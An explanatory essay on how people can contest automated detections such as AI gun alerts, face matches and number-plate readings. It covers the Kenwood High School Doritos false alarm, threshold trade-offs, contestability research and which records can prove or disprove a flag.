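# Contesting automated detections: human review, evidence and accountability

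## How an automated detection becomes an official action

An automated detection is a computer system's output indicating that an image, file, text or record shows a particular person, object or offence. Police forces run face-matching software on camera footage, online services scan uploaded files for illegal images, universities check essays with detectors for machine-written text, and school districts connect their security cameras to gun-detection software. The software seldom punishes anyone by itself. It passes the detection on for attention as a *flag* (vendors also write "alert" or "match"), and somebody then decides whether to fine, stop, arrest or charge the person. That person may have good reason to dispute the flag, but how far they can do so depends a good deal on what other people saw, wrote down and passed on before the person learned of it.

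### The alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was waiting outside the school with friends after football practice. He had put an empty Doritos bag in his pocket. Several police officers pulled up, pointed guns at him and shouted at him to get on the ground. They handcuffed him, searched him and found the bag, he told The Baltimore Banner. Allen and three friends sued in November 2026, alleging that officers handcuffed and searched all four. CBS News, in *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, reported that four students were detained and one was searched.

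The school's cameras fed Omnilert, a gun-detection product the district had bought in 2023. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police and a councilman, describes how the process should run. The software issues an alert when an object in the picture has certain characteristics of a firearm. Trained staff in the district's Department of School Safety immediately review the alert and validate or cancel it. They notify the police if they validate it, and no one takes further action if they cancel it. Other administrators also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

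According to the same statement, Omnilert issued the alert at 7:04 that evening. By 7:06 the district's executive director of school safety, its safety manager and a liaison from the county police had looked at it and cancelled it. At 7:17 the school's principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, the officer called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23 in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

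That chronology omits a human check by Omnilert. The company told CBS News, for *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, that its staff had seen an image closely resembling a gun, verified it and forwarded it within seconds. The district's staff reviewed the same detection and rejected it. The software had given the image a confidence rating of 90 per cent, according to the students' complaint as reported in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

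Even what the software reacted to is in dispute. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. Maryland's Inspector General for Education, who investigated, concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip, and not to the bag, The Baltimore Banner reported. When police showed Allen the image, he did not agree that it looked like a gun.

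The description of the object became more certain as it passed from one person to the next. Omnilert's alert concerned a possible firearm. The principal's message to the resource officer said the object "might not" be a weapon, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which relays reporting by Ars Technica. By the time patrol officers drove to the school, the report was of a person with a weapon, and it mentioned neither the principal's doubt nor the reviewers' cancellation. The students allege that the officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*.

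The students' lawyer says that the principal overrode the cancellation of the alert. District officials say that she did not know about the cancellation, and the Inspector General's findings favour the district on this point. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. A user who zooms in this way on a phone can miss the text announcing a cancellation. The principal told investigators that she had tried to reach safety staff, and that she noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the grounds. No court has yet examined either account. Her not knowing would explain only part of the failure, because the resource officer also called for help without checking the alert's status, although a colleague in his own police department had helped to cancel it eleven minutes earlier.

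### The steps, and the people at each of them

Most automated detection follows similar steps. A *sensor* (a camera, a scanner, an upload folder) supplies the input. Software gives the input a numerical *score* for how closely it resembles what the software is searching for, and flags it if the score is above a *threshold*. The *evidence file* is everything that the human receives with the flag; at Kenwood it included a text message, a picture and a link to a video. The remaining steps are *review*, *action*, *notice* to the person affected and, if that person objects, a *challenge*.

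The *developer* is the organisation that makes the system, here Omnilert. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses it on people, here the school district. A *reviewer* confirms or rejects the flag, and a *deciding officer* acts on a confirmed flag. At Kenwood, Omnilert also supplied some of the reviewers. It is hard to name one deciding officer there, because the principal asked for help, the resource officer called the precinct, a dispatcher sent cars and the patrol officers chose to draw their guns.

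Armed police arrived nineteen minutes after the alert. Allen could not explain in that time what he was holding, because he did not know that anyone was asking. The students say they learned of the false alert only after the detention. They sued in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County almost thirteen months later. Scholars and regulators use the term *contestability* for the practical ability to have a detection re-examined and corrected, which in this case existed only after the harm.

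### False flags, misses and the threshold

A *false flag* is a flag for something that was not there, or for the wrong person. A *miss* is a failure to flag something that was there. For a given system, lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false flags. Suppose 10 guns and 10,000 harmless objects pass a set of cameras. With the threshold at 0.9, the software flags 6 of the guns and 20 of the harmless objects. When the operator lowers the threshold to 0.5, the software flags 9 guns and 400 harmless objects. It detects three more guns but produces 380 more false flags, and the proportion of flags that are really guns falls from 23 per cent to about 2 per cent.

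The example also shows that a 90 per cent confidence rating does not mean a 90 per cent chance of a gun. At the higher threshold in the invented case, the system flagged only objects that scored at least 0.9, yet more than three in four flags were false because harmless objects far outnumber guns.

Where should the threshold sit? Suppose that a miss costs *M*, a false flag costs *F*, and the true probability that the object is a gun is *p*. Flagging is the better bet when the expected cost of staying silent exceeds the expected cost of raising the alarm:

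*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing a gun is 99 times as bad as a false flag, the system should flag anything with at least a 1 per cent chance of being a gun. Omnilert defended its design to WMAR-2 News in roughly these terms, saying that it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome.

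That is a respectable argument, but it depends on what *F* includes. If a false flag only takes up ten seconds of a safety officer's time, a very low threshold makes sense. If some false flags end with police pointing guns at teenagers, *F* is far larger and the threshold should be higher. The developer's case for a sensitive system therefore depends on how well the deployer reviews its flags.

In Baltimore County, the Inspector General found that staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1 per cent required a call to law enforcement, according to The Baltimore Banner. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reported this as a finding that 99 per cent of alerts were false positives, but an alert for a toy gun or an armed police officer might be accurate and still need no response. The students' lawyer put the number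 at 12 false positives a day across the county, all of which reviewers have to dismiss. With the roughly 9,500 cameras that the Inspector General counted, that is about one false positive per camera every two years.

Omnilert's system has also missed a real gun. In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed a fellow student in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, where the system was installed. An injured student is suing the company, and his complaint quotes a district spokesperson as saying that the gunman was not close enough for the system to get an accurate reading, according to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*. If that explanation is right, a lower threshold might not have helped much, because a gun that the camera barely captures may score no higher than a phone.

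A system that raises many false alarms can also miss real weapons. In neighbouring Baltimore City, 27 high schools use walk-through scanners from another company, Evolv. School officials said that about 30 per cent of 14,000 morning entries set off an alert, or some 4,200 a day, nearly always for a laptop, a can or a drink container, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator, has alleged that Evolv's scanners failed to detect weapons in several schools. Changing the alert threshold can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, so reducing both requires a better sensor or better software.

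### Approving an action and watching one

Engineers distinguish a human *in* the loop, who must approve each action before it happens, from a human *on* the loop, who monitors the process and can step in. If the human does nothing, the process stops in the first case but continues in the second.

On paper, Baltimore County had the stricter arrangement. Myriam Rogers, the superintendent at the time, told CBS News that "humans have to verify." But the system sent the Kenwood alert to fifteen people, five from the school system and ten from the county police. According to the complaint, the district had configured it to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert's own staff approved an alert, before the district's reviewers had decided. Even recipients who were meant only to be aware of the alert could see a picture of a boy apparently carrying a gun and phone someone about it.

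This turned the reviewers' decision from an approval into a veto. When an action needs approval, reviewers can stop it by withholding approval, without telling anyone else, but a veto works only if it reaches everyone who might otherwise act. The three officials who cancelled the Kenwood alert judged the image correctly and quickly, but their decision did not stop the patrol cars.

The proposed fixes differ on this point. The district promised retraining, reminders about which messages are for awareness only, and an instruction that worried administrators should contact senior staff directly. The Inspector General recommended training twice a year, a review of how many people receive alerts, and use of the Omnilert app in place of text messages. Investigators had heard that administrators received in-person training before the system went live, but they could not verify it because no one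 gave them attendance records. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, goes further on its page *Omnilert*. It wants cancellations to appear automatically in the police dispatch system and dispatchers to verify an alert's status before they send anyone. Training helps people remember to check, but requiring dispatchers to check would restore something like an approval step. That seems the more reliable fix, although it would still depend on the dispatcher knowing that the call began with an automated alert.

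None of this guarantees that the person who approves a detection has examined it carefully. Omnilert's staff could have stopped the Kenwood alert but let it through. They may have honestly misread a poor image, or shown *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other information that should raise doubt.

### Answering for the result

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, gives the standard definition of accountability. It is a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum* in which the actor has an obligation to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An organisation that publishes a timeline has been transparent, but by this definition it has not yet been accountable, because publication alone does not put anyone in a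 position to question it and judge the answers.

*Liability* is a legal duty to pay or be punished for a harm. It can come without much accountability, since a defendant can settle a claim and explain nothing. *Blame* requires even less, because people can assign it without a forum. The students' complaint cites laughing text messages between the principal and the resource officer after the detention, and readers of the press coverage will have formed a view of both. That view does not establish who decided that fifteen people should receive an alert before the district's own reviewers had ruled on it, or why.

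By Bovens's test, the Inspector General's inquiry was a modest forum. It investigated, made findings and required a written response from the district, which agreed to adopt the recommendations. The lawsuit offers a forum with stronger consequences. The students are suing Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual school and police officials, seeking damages and an order barring the county and its schools from using such systems until adequate procedures are in place.

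In their statements so far, those defendants have each relied on the human check. Shortly after the incident, Omnilert stated that its system had "operated as designed" and that its involvement ended once the event was marked as resolved. Rogers said that the program had done what it was supposed to do by alerting people to examine the detection. After the students sued, Omnilert apologised to them and added that the cancellation showed why human review matters. The developer could excuse a false flag because people would review it, and the district could defend the software because its own people had reviewed the flag correctly. Yet the principal, who had no assigned part in the review, started the police response. Does putting a person between the flag and the action make anyone more answerable for the result, or does it mainly give each organisation someone else to blame?

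## What a person needs in order to contest a detection

Three officials in Baltimore County rejected the Kenwood alert within two minutes, but Taki Allen, the boy in the picture, could not dispute it until police had handcuffed and searched him. Researchers have used the word "contestability" for both the user's power to override a machine and the affected person's power to dispute its output, though a system can offer one without the other.

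### Whose power to object?

Hirsch and colleagues (2017), writing about machine learning in mental health care, wanted the experts who use a system to be able to question the predictions they rely on. In *Shaping Our Tools* (2019), Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli made a similar case for software that helps doctors with medical decisions. They argued that contestability has advantages over transparency and explanation, and that it does more than existing rules to keep professionals actively engaged with the software. Any benefit to patients would come only through their doctors.

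European data protection law gives people a right to contest some automated decisions, and this drew attention to the person affected. Almada's *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019) treated human intervention as a way for people to protect their rights and interests. In *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, Sarra (2020) argued that contesting a decision requires more than having a human step in or making a general objection to the result. The legal scholars Kaminski and Urban, in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), called the right "barely articulated" in the regulation, as Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) note in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) distinguished "contestability", for expert users, from "contestation", for the people affected by the decisions, and drew on administrative law for ways to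 support contestation.

The design framework that Alfrink and colleagues published in 2023 defines contestability through a "procedural relationship" between the people subject to decisions and the humans in control. The philosophers Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, find this too broad because it also covers whether an organisation should be using the system at all. They define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, which for them includes having it reviewed, corrected or run again.

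The narrower definition is more useful for detections, because even a reviewer with full power to override the software sees only the evidence file. Unlike Allen, the three officials who looked at his picture did not know what he was holding, but they happened to judge it correctly without his input. When a reviewer judges a picture wrongly, the person in it often has the missing information.

### Explanation, recourse and contestation

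Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan application. The bank may explain that the applicant's debts are too high for her income. It may also offer what computer scientists call *recourse*, advice on how to get a different result next time, such as paying off a credit card. Neither helps much if the bank has recorded someone else's debts under her name. To contest the decision, she must be able to check whether it was correct. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues that research and regulation have concentrated on explanation and mistaken it for the power to challenge a decision.

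Recourse assumes that the decision was right. As Huang and Grote point out, it is also cooperative, since a bank loses nothing by telling a customer how to become a better borrower. Contestation is adversarial, because an institution that helps people find its errors may lose their trust or have to pay for the harm. Recourse also requires facts about things that people can change, such as their savings, while a complaint of discrimination usually requires facts about something they cannot change, such as race or age.

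Recourse, in the sense of telling people what they could change to get a different result, doesn't help someone who has been wrongly flagged. An innocent man gains nothing from learning that the software would not have matched him if he had worn glasses, though a thief could use that information to avoid a match. Nor does it help a student who wrote her own essay to learn that the detector would have passed a version with more varied sentences. Neither of them did anything wrong on this occasion, so neither needs to behave differently next time.

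Huang and Grote also distinguish contestation from *justification*, the case for using a model on a whole population. Developers and deployers have to make that case, generally with test results. But if a model is right 95 per cent of the time, a person who disputes its output has to show that this output is among the 5 per cent that are wrong, and they need evidence beyond the test results to do so.

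### Two ways for a decision to be wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues turn this into a set of definitions. Suppose a university wants to penalise students who cheated in an exam. Let *y* be 1 if a student cheated and 0 if she did not. The university cannot observe *y*, so it uses features *x*, such as the answers she submitted. Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that a student with those features cheated, and let τ be the threshold above which the university will accuse her.

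- The *normatively correct* decision is *y* itself, which means accusing those who cheated and nobody else.
- The *epistemically correct* decision is to accuse if *p*(*x*) > τ.
- The *actual* decision is to accuse if *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ, where *p̂* is the model's estimate of the probability and *x̃* is the set of features on record. Either may be wrong.

A decision is *normatively contestable* if it differs from *y*, and *epistemically contestable* if it differs from what the true features and true probability warrant. "Normative" here refers to the university's own aim of penalising cheats, whatever others think of it.

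Suppose the threshold for an accusation, τ, is 0.95. An honest student happens to write in a way that, 97 times in 100, comes from a cheat. Accusing her is epistemically correct even though the accusation is false, so she can examine the detector at length and find nothing wrong with it. Another student did cheat, but a faulty model gives a probability of 0.98 when his answers warrant only 0.6. He therefore has an epistemic ground for contesting a true accusation.

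Explanations of the model help her even less than this suggests. A *counterfactual explanation* names a small change to the input that would have reversed the output. Suppose she learns that changing four words would have cleared her, and everyone agrees that those words should make no difference. One of the two results must be wrong, but it may be the one that clears her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove versions of this point for three popular explanation methods, and conclude that each can reveal at most an error somewhere near the person's case. One of them, LIME, fits a simple linear model around the case to show which features pushed the score up or down. A surprising LIME result may show only that the model's estimated probability is wrong near her case, even if every decision there is correct. Most models make errors somewhere, so evidence of a nearby error is a weak reason to reverse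 a detection.

They propose three stronger kinds of evidence. The most technical is *predictive multiplicity*. A developer could have trained many equally good models on the same data, differing only in choices such as the random starting point. If 70 out of 100 such models would flag the student and 30 would not, at least 30 are wrong, whichever answer her features warrant. A model picked at random from the set therefore has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her, provided that her recorded features are right. The second kind is a *wrong feature value*. For example, the university recorded her submission at 2 a.m. when she submitted at 2 p.m., and correcting the time changes the model's output.

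*Overruling evidence* is evidence outside *x*. Drafts, handwritten notes or a document's version history can show that a student wrote her own text, even though the detector never considered them. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, for ideal models, taking more evidence into account can never increase the expected number of wrong decisions. Overruling evidence is the only one of the three that comes close to *y*. A student with a good version history can win her case without disputing anything about the detector.

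The argument depends on decision makers acting on their own aims. For example, a professor who wants to punish only cheats should welcome a student's drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should supply the evidence and who should mediate when the two sides' interests conflict. Such a conflict may well arise once a company or police force has publicly defended its detection.

### Enough to reopen a case, enough to reverse it

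Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for a person's evidence: it can be strong enough to start a review (the *triggering standard*) or strong enough to reverse the decision (the *overturn standard*). Their definition of contestability uses the triggering standard, which requires a serious possibility of error.

Requiring as much evidence to reopen a case as to overturn a detection can trap an innocent person. If a police force will reopen a face match only when the suspect proves that he was elsewhere, he may need the full footage to prove it, but may get it only after the force reopens the case. A colleague's statement that he was at work that afternoon ought to be enough for the force to look again, even if it would not settle the matter.

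The distinction between grounds for review and grounds for reversal also helps to rank the evidence. If equally good models split 70 to 30 in favor of the accusation, that is a strong reason for a review. Freiesleben and colleagues count such a split among the evidence that can warrant reversal, which seems too generous when most of the models support the accusation. A reliable record placing the suspect in another town can justify both a review and a reversal.

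Huang and Grote assume for simplicity that the decision is fully automated, and they acknowledge that a human decision maker complicates their account. A reviewer can correct a bad output but can also misuse a good one. A person reviews most detections that lead to police action or a disciplinary charge, so the person flagged also needs to know what the reviewer looked at and why they confirmed the flag. Otherwise the reviewer's judgement becomes a second opaque decision.

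### Five ways for a challenge to fail

Good evidence is of little use if nobody has to consider it. Stewart describes five kinds of failure, any one of which can block a challenge. His examples come mostly from credit, hiring and online platforms, but all five can also occur with detections.

- *Opacity.* The person does not know why the decision was made. An officer arrests a man without mentioning that software suggested him.
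- *Explanation without evidence.* The officer tells him that the system matched his face with a score of 0.87, and he has no means of checking it.
- *Evidence without a forum.* A shop bans him after a match and shows him the picture, but has no procedure for objecting.
- *A forum without standards.* A university hears a student's appeal but has never said what would count as proof that she wrote her essay.
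- *Standards without a remedy.* The shop admits its mistake and leaves his face on the watchlist.

Stewart thinks most existing rules address opacity, and he concentrates on cases where people receive an explanation but no evidence. He collected 168 cases from 2012 to 2025 in which people or regulators challenged algorithmic decisions through legal or formal administrative channels. They concerned employment, housing, health care, credit and insurance, public benefits, criminal justice and online platforms. Of the 120 cases he counted as resolved, challengers without access to evidence about the system succeeded in 1 of 11, and those with full or partial access succeeded in 101 of 109. Success meant a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

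Challengers with access to evidence still lost eight cases, six of them against online platforms. Stewart attributes those six losses to Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post. The quality of the organisation's explanation seemed to make no difference. Among challengers with evidence, the success rate was 94 per cent both where the organisation had explained its decision in detail and where it had explained nothing. All four challengers who received detailed explanations without evidence lost, but four cases can support only a tentative conclusion.

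Stewart acknowledges that he coded every case himself, with no independent coder to check him. When he recoded 50 of them two weeks later, his judgements on access matched the earlier ones 94 per cent of the time. His sample leaves out everyone who gave up before making a formal challenge. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and claimants whose evidence reveals no fault may drop theirs. Judges may also be more willing to order disclosure in cases that already look strong, so the strength of a case could explain both the access to evidence and the win. He therefore does not claim that giving people evidence would cause more of them to win.

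Stewart's classification of borderline cases is another reason for caution. He recorded partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general, so a case could count as having evidence partly because it was well argued. His counts are also inconsistent, since another of his tables has 1 success in 13 for cases without access, while his list of cases gives 1 in 14, including three losses decided on arbitration issues. The gap in success rates between cases with and without access is large under any of these counts, but it doesn't show how much access would improve a wrongly flagged person's chances. The better argument for access, which Stewart also makes, is fairness, because a case that fails for lack of evidence has never had its merits examined.

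### A detection asserts a fact

Much of this literature uses a loan or job application as its standard example. A lender predicts whether an applicant will repay, and if it rejects her, nobody can observe whether she would have. A detection, by contrast, is a claim about something that has already happened or is happening now, such as that a man was in a shop at ten past two or that a student did not write an essay. The claim is already true or false, and there are often relevant records outside the software.

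A person contesting a detection usually needs counter-evidence more than an explanation of the model. Explaining why face-matching software produced a high score does not establish whether the person was there. An alibi can defeat a face match without anyone learning how the software compares faces. The full footage may also show a tattoo or a limp that a still image does not.

Information about the model matters more when a person has little other evidence. A student who typed her essay in one sitting and kept no drafts may have only the text detector's record of mistakes to support her case. Error rates also matter when a reviewer misreads a score. If the reviewer takes a score of 0.87 to mean an 87 per cent chance that the suspect is the thief, a colleague's memory will seem weak by comparison. The suspect may then have to show that the score measures similarity, not the probability that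 he is the thief.

Stewart proposes a right to test the system with altered inputs, which he calls *counterfactual interrogation*. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a protected copy of the system, and could then submit up to 50 modified versions of their case. The copy would return scores, with a margin of uncertainty and a ranking, but would not reveal the model's internal workings. The organisation would have to use the version of the system that made the original decision. If it had not kept that version, the presumption would favour the challenger.

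In one invented example, a hiring system gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. This shows her that the system is sensitive to a sign of her age, which the employer must justify on appeal. Huang and Grote also favour letting people put their own questions to a model, because an organisation that chooses the explanations can select harmless ones.

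This test could be powerful in a hiring complaint, since the system's sensitivity to changed inputs may itself be the wrong. It would be less powerful against a face match. If brightening the still moves a suspect from first to fortieth on the list of candidates, the match is fragile and a reviewer should look again, but the test does not show that he was somewhere else. Stewart accepts that a divergence gives grounds for appeal but does not automatically reverse the decision. He also would not let the public, including suspects, directly test systems used in criminal investigations. An inspector general would run the tests instead, and prosecutors would disclose material during the case.

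When the mistake is in the input, a person needs something simpler, which is to see the data and check it. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant whose bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. A counterfactual explanation might happen to reveal the error, but the bank could just show her the file and ask whether it is correct. For a camera detection, the equivalent is to check the picture, the clock and the location before debating the algorithm.

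### A wrongly matched face

Suppose a thief takes perfume from a chemist's shop at 2.10 p.m. on 3 March. Police run a still from the shop's camera through face-matching software, which compares it with old custody photographs and returns a ranked list of candidates. A reviewer confirms the top candidate, Daniel, who has a score of 0.87, and officers arrest him on 14 April. Daniel is a warehouse worker who was on shift eight miles away at the time of the theft. The list below sets out what he would need to contest the match properly, which is more than many legal systems would give him.

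| What Daniel needs | From whom | By when | What he can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The place, date and time of the theft, and the fact that software suggested him | The police | On arrest, before any interview | Look for records of where he was |
| The still and the full recording around it | The police, who obtain it from the shop | Police save it when they run the search; he sees it before any charge | Compare height, build, clothing and movement |
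| The unedited still, any edited version, his custody photograph, the candidate list, the scores and the threshold | The police | Before any charge | See whether someone altered the image or other candidates scored nearly as high |
| The reviewer's written reasons and any corroboration | The police | Before any charge | Find out whether anything besides the match points to him |
| The software's version and its error rates on pictures of similar quality | The developer, through the police | In time for an expert to study them before a hearing | Stop people from reading the score as a probability |
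| A reasoned answer to his challenge | A police officer or prosecutor who did not make the match | Before any charge, and within hours if he is in custody | Correct a misunderstanding or take the dispute to court |
| A written withdrawal | The police, who send it to everyone who received the match | As soon as they clear him | Prevent another stop or ban based on the same error |

The warehouse overwrites its camera footage after 30 days, so the recording that would have cleared Daniel disappeared on 2 April, twelve days before he knew he needed it. A deadline that starts with the arrest, however long, comes too late to save that recording. The police can save the shop's footage when they run their search, but they do not yet know that the warehouse's footage matters. They could ask Daniel where he was before deciding to arrest him, and the earlier they ask, the more evidence he can show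 them if he is innocent.

He still has the record of his swipe card. Suppose the match and the reviewer's opinion together make it 60 per cent likely that he is the thief. If he was at work, the chance that the record would exist is 90 per cent. If he was in the shop, it is 2 per cent, because a colleague might have swiped the card for him. The odds of guilt then change from 60:40 to (60 × 0.02):(40 × 0.90), or 1.2:36, which is a probability of about 3 per cent. An explanation that the software had relied mainly on the area around his eyes would be about as likely whether or not he was the thief, so it would not change the 60 per cent.

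### The case against wide rights to contest

Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that, to support challenges, an organisation would have to train extra models to report predictive multiplicity and read the evidence people sent in, and that it might expose trade secrets by letting people query its system. They reply that an organisation unable to support a challenge should perhaps not automate the decision. Stewart expects the number of challenges to be manageable. Americans file about 8 million disputes a year over their credit records, equal to roughly 4 per cent of the number of people with active records, and he puts the cost at $5 to $10 per dispute, or $40 million to $80 million a year. A disputed face match that needs an image expert would cost far more per case.

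The duties should depend on what happens to the person. When one of Baltimore City's school scanners goes off, a guard can usually settle the matter by looking in the bag, so nobody needs a candidate list or a written ruling. The case for a proper procedure is much stronger if the guard calls the police or the school suspends the pupil.

People may also use what they learn to evade the system. Stewart answers that 50 queries would explore less than 1 per cent of a typical system's possible inputs. He adds that American housing campaigners have sent matched pairs of applicants to landlords since 1968 without the gaming that critics predicted. But a would-be shoplifter needs to find only one disguise that defeats a face-matching system, so the argument is less reassuring for detections than for loans. Organisations could also cheat by making a system behave well only on test queries, as some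 carmakers did with emissions tests. The risk of evasion comes mostly from letting people query the system. Telling Daniel the time and place of the theft, or showing him the footage, would help him most and teach him hardly anything about how to defeat the software.

Rights that depend on asking the right question favour people who can afford advice. In Stewart's sample, government agencies had evidence in all 34 of their resolved cases, while private lawyers and people representing themselves had it in 23 of 32. Huang and Grote compare the problem to a patient with an unexplained headance who knows his own habits but not which of them are relevant. They suggest case workers who know the system and earlier disputes, though they admit that this adds to the expense. For detections, a cheaper partial remedy is to make the police or the school hand over the basic items without being asked, since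 Daniel is unlikely to request a candidate list if he has never heard of one.

Even a perfect appeal corrects only one decision. In the invented gun detector example, the lower threshold produced 400 false flags. All 400 people could contest their flags and show that they had no gun without showing that the threshold was wrong, because a district that chose it to avoid missing guns has accepted such errors in advance. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside disputes over the threshold as ethical questions, separate from whether the district applied it correctly. Someone has to look at all 400 cases together to judge whether missing fewer guns justifies the false flags. The only success that Stewart records without access to evidence also dealt with many cases together. In 2021 California reversed mass lockouts by a fraud-detection system for public benefits, after a public outcry and pressure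 from legislators.

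## What screenshots and logs tell the officer, and what they leave out

Daniel, the wrongly matched warehouse worker, needed the full recording, the other candidates and the scores from the police, who can hand these over only if they have them. An officer who acts on a flag may have just a picture, a name and a line of text, because each person or program that handles a detection tends to pass on less than it received. The missing items are often the ones that would have exposed an error, although leaving some out is sensible because nobody can study a list of 500 faces at the roadside.

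### From the camera to the officer's screen

Suppose the chemist's camera recorded the perfume thief for forty seconds, and someone chose one frame, cropped it around the face and brightened it. An officer who sees only that image misses the clues to height and movement in the frames before and after. The officer may also misjudge the image quality, because a face that was 40 pixels wide in the recording can fill a phone screen, and smoothing can make the enlargement look more detailed than it is.

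Face-matching software turns the crop into a set of numbers, compares them with the numbers for every photograph in its database, and ranks the results. Daniel came top with a score of 0.87. If the next two men scored 0.86 and 0.85, the software barely separated the three of them, but an officer who receives only Daniel's photograph cannot know that. The right person may be anywhere on such a list, or missing from it, according to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the ACLU and its allies filed in an Ohio murder case. The brief quotes a Detroit police employee's testimony that searches there could return up to 500 candidates.

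The size of the database matters as much as the score. Let *f* be the chance that a photograph of an unrelated person scores above the threshold, and let *N* be the number of photographs searched. If the comparisons are independent, the search returns *f* × *N* wrong candidates on average, and the chance of at least one is about 1 − *e*^(−*fN*). If *f* is one in 10 million, a search of 100,000 custody photographs has a 1 per cent chance of returning at least one wrong candidate, and a search of 10 million has a 63 per cent chance. Clearview AI, which made the software in the Ohio case, advertises more than 70 billion images collected from the internet. On the same assumptions, a search of that many would return about 7,000 wrong candidates.

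In practice an operator would raise the threshold or keep only the top few results. The strangers who remain are those who look most like the suspect. Knowing that the candidate came from billions of images gives a reviewer reason to be cautious about a strong resemblance, which otherwise looks like better evidence than it is.

The *software version* is easy to overlook. If a developer retrains its system, the meaning of a score of 0.87 may change. If the police install an update between Daniel's arrest and his hearing, an expert who then repeats the search will be testing a different version.

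### The number plate in Toledo

On 11 April 2024 a roadside camera in Toledo, Ohio, sent police a stolen-vehicle alert for a red Dodge pickup driven by Brandon Upchurch. The camera belonged to a network run by Flock, whose software converts photographs of number plates into text and checks it against a list of wanted plates. The software had reportedly misread a 7 as a 2. A police officer, Adrian Wilson, stopped the truck at gunpoint and later released a police dog, which seized Upchurch by the arm.

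*Albion and Hood K-9 Contact 04/11/2024* (2024), a public briefing by Toledo Police, describes Flock's image of the plate on a red Dodge Ram and adds that the plate was registered to a Chevrolet Malibu. It is unclear whether Wilson opened the image before the stop, or whether anyone could have read the digit in it and seen the mistake. The police report described the plate as "misshapen and angled down", according to WTOL, a local television station, so a person might have misread the same photograph.

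The image showed that the plate did not belong to the vehicle. That mismatch should have prompted a check, but it was not clear evidence of a machine error, because thieves put stolen plates on other vehicles. The department described the plate as "altered" in its own briefing.

Wilson could also see the plate itself. According to Upchurch's lawsuit, quoted in Atlanta Black Star's *What Is All You Doing, Man?*, Wilson did not compare it with the alert before drawing his gun. He then read the real number to a dispatcher while asking for backup, and continued the stop because Upchurch's behaviour made him suspect "something more to the situation". The lawsuit says that he told the arriving officers that Upchurch was not complying, but not that the plate didn't match the alert. They pointed their weapons at the truck without knowing this.

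According to the police report, officers noticed the misreading later, after they had arrested Upchurch. A recording of the radio call would help settle the disagreement, but the Flock alert would not. Wilson received a verbal reprimand for "failing to verify the plate as stolen", and the charges against Upchurch were dismissed that August. He has since agreed to a settlement, which needed the city council's approval. Atlanta Black Star gives the two plates as JLL 7637 and JLL 7362. These differ in three places, so if the camera misread only one digit, someone has since miscopied a number.

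A picture helps only if the officer compares it with an accurate record. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier) includes an account by a writer whom police arrested after Flock cameras tracked his Range Rover. The plates reported stolen were New Jersey plates numbered 34 03 DTM, and his were 34 10 DTM. Whoever entered the theft left out the small middle digits and recorded "34 DTM", and Flock's software also ignored the small digits when it read his plate. An officer could have carefully compared the photograph with the alert and found that the large characters matched, but the original theft report would have shown the difference.

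### What each record can prove

These disputes depend on different kinds of records. A *screenshot* is a copy of what appeared on a screen, and a still taken from a video has similar strengths and weaknesses. A *native recording* is the file as the camera saved it. A *system log* lists what the software received, produced and sent, and a *reviewer's action log* lists what a person did with that information.

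| Record | What it can prove | Who controls it | How someone can alter or lose it | What protects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | What one screen or frame looked like | The person who took it, then anyone who receives a copy | Cropping, editing, repeated compression, loss of the file's date and source | The original file, and a statement from the person who took it |
| Native recording | The order of events in front of the camera, at full available quality | The camera's owner | Automatic overwriting, export at lower quality, a wrong clock | An early request to preserve it, a hash and a custody record |
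| System log | Which input, database, version and threshold produced a flag, if the system records them | The developer or deployer, depending on whose servers hold it | Settings that record too little, scheduled deletion, changes by an administrator | Linked hashes, limited access and a copy held elsewhere |
| Reviewer's action log | Which account opened a flag, what it displayed and what the user decided | Usually the deployer | Shared logins, or reasons typed in after the event | Individual logins and entries that users cannot overwrite |

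A screenshot is often the only one of these the officer sees, and it is the easiest to take out of context. It can still matter a great deal. A screenshot of the alert on Wilson's screen would show whether he had the photograph and how large it was, which a native camera file would not.

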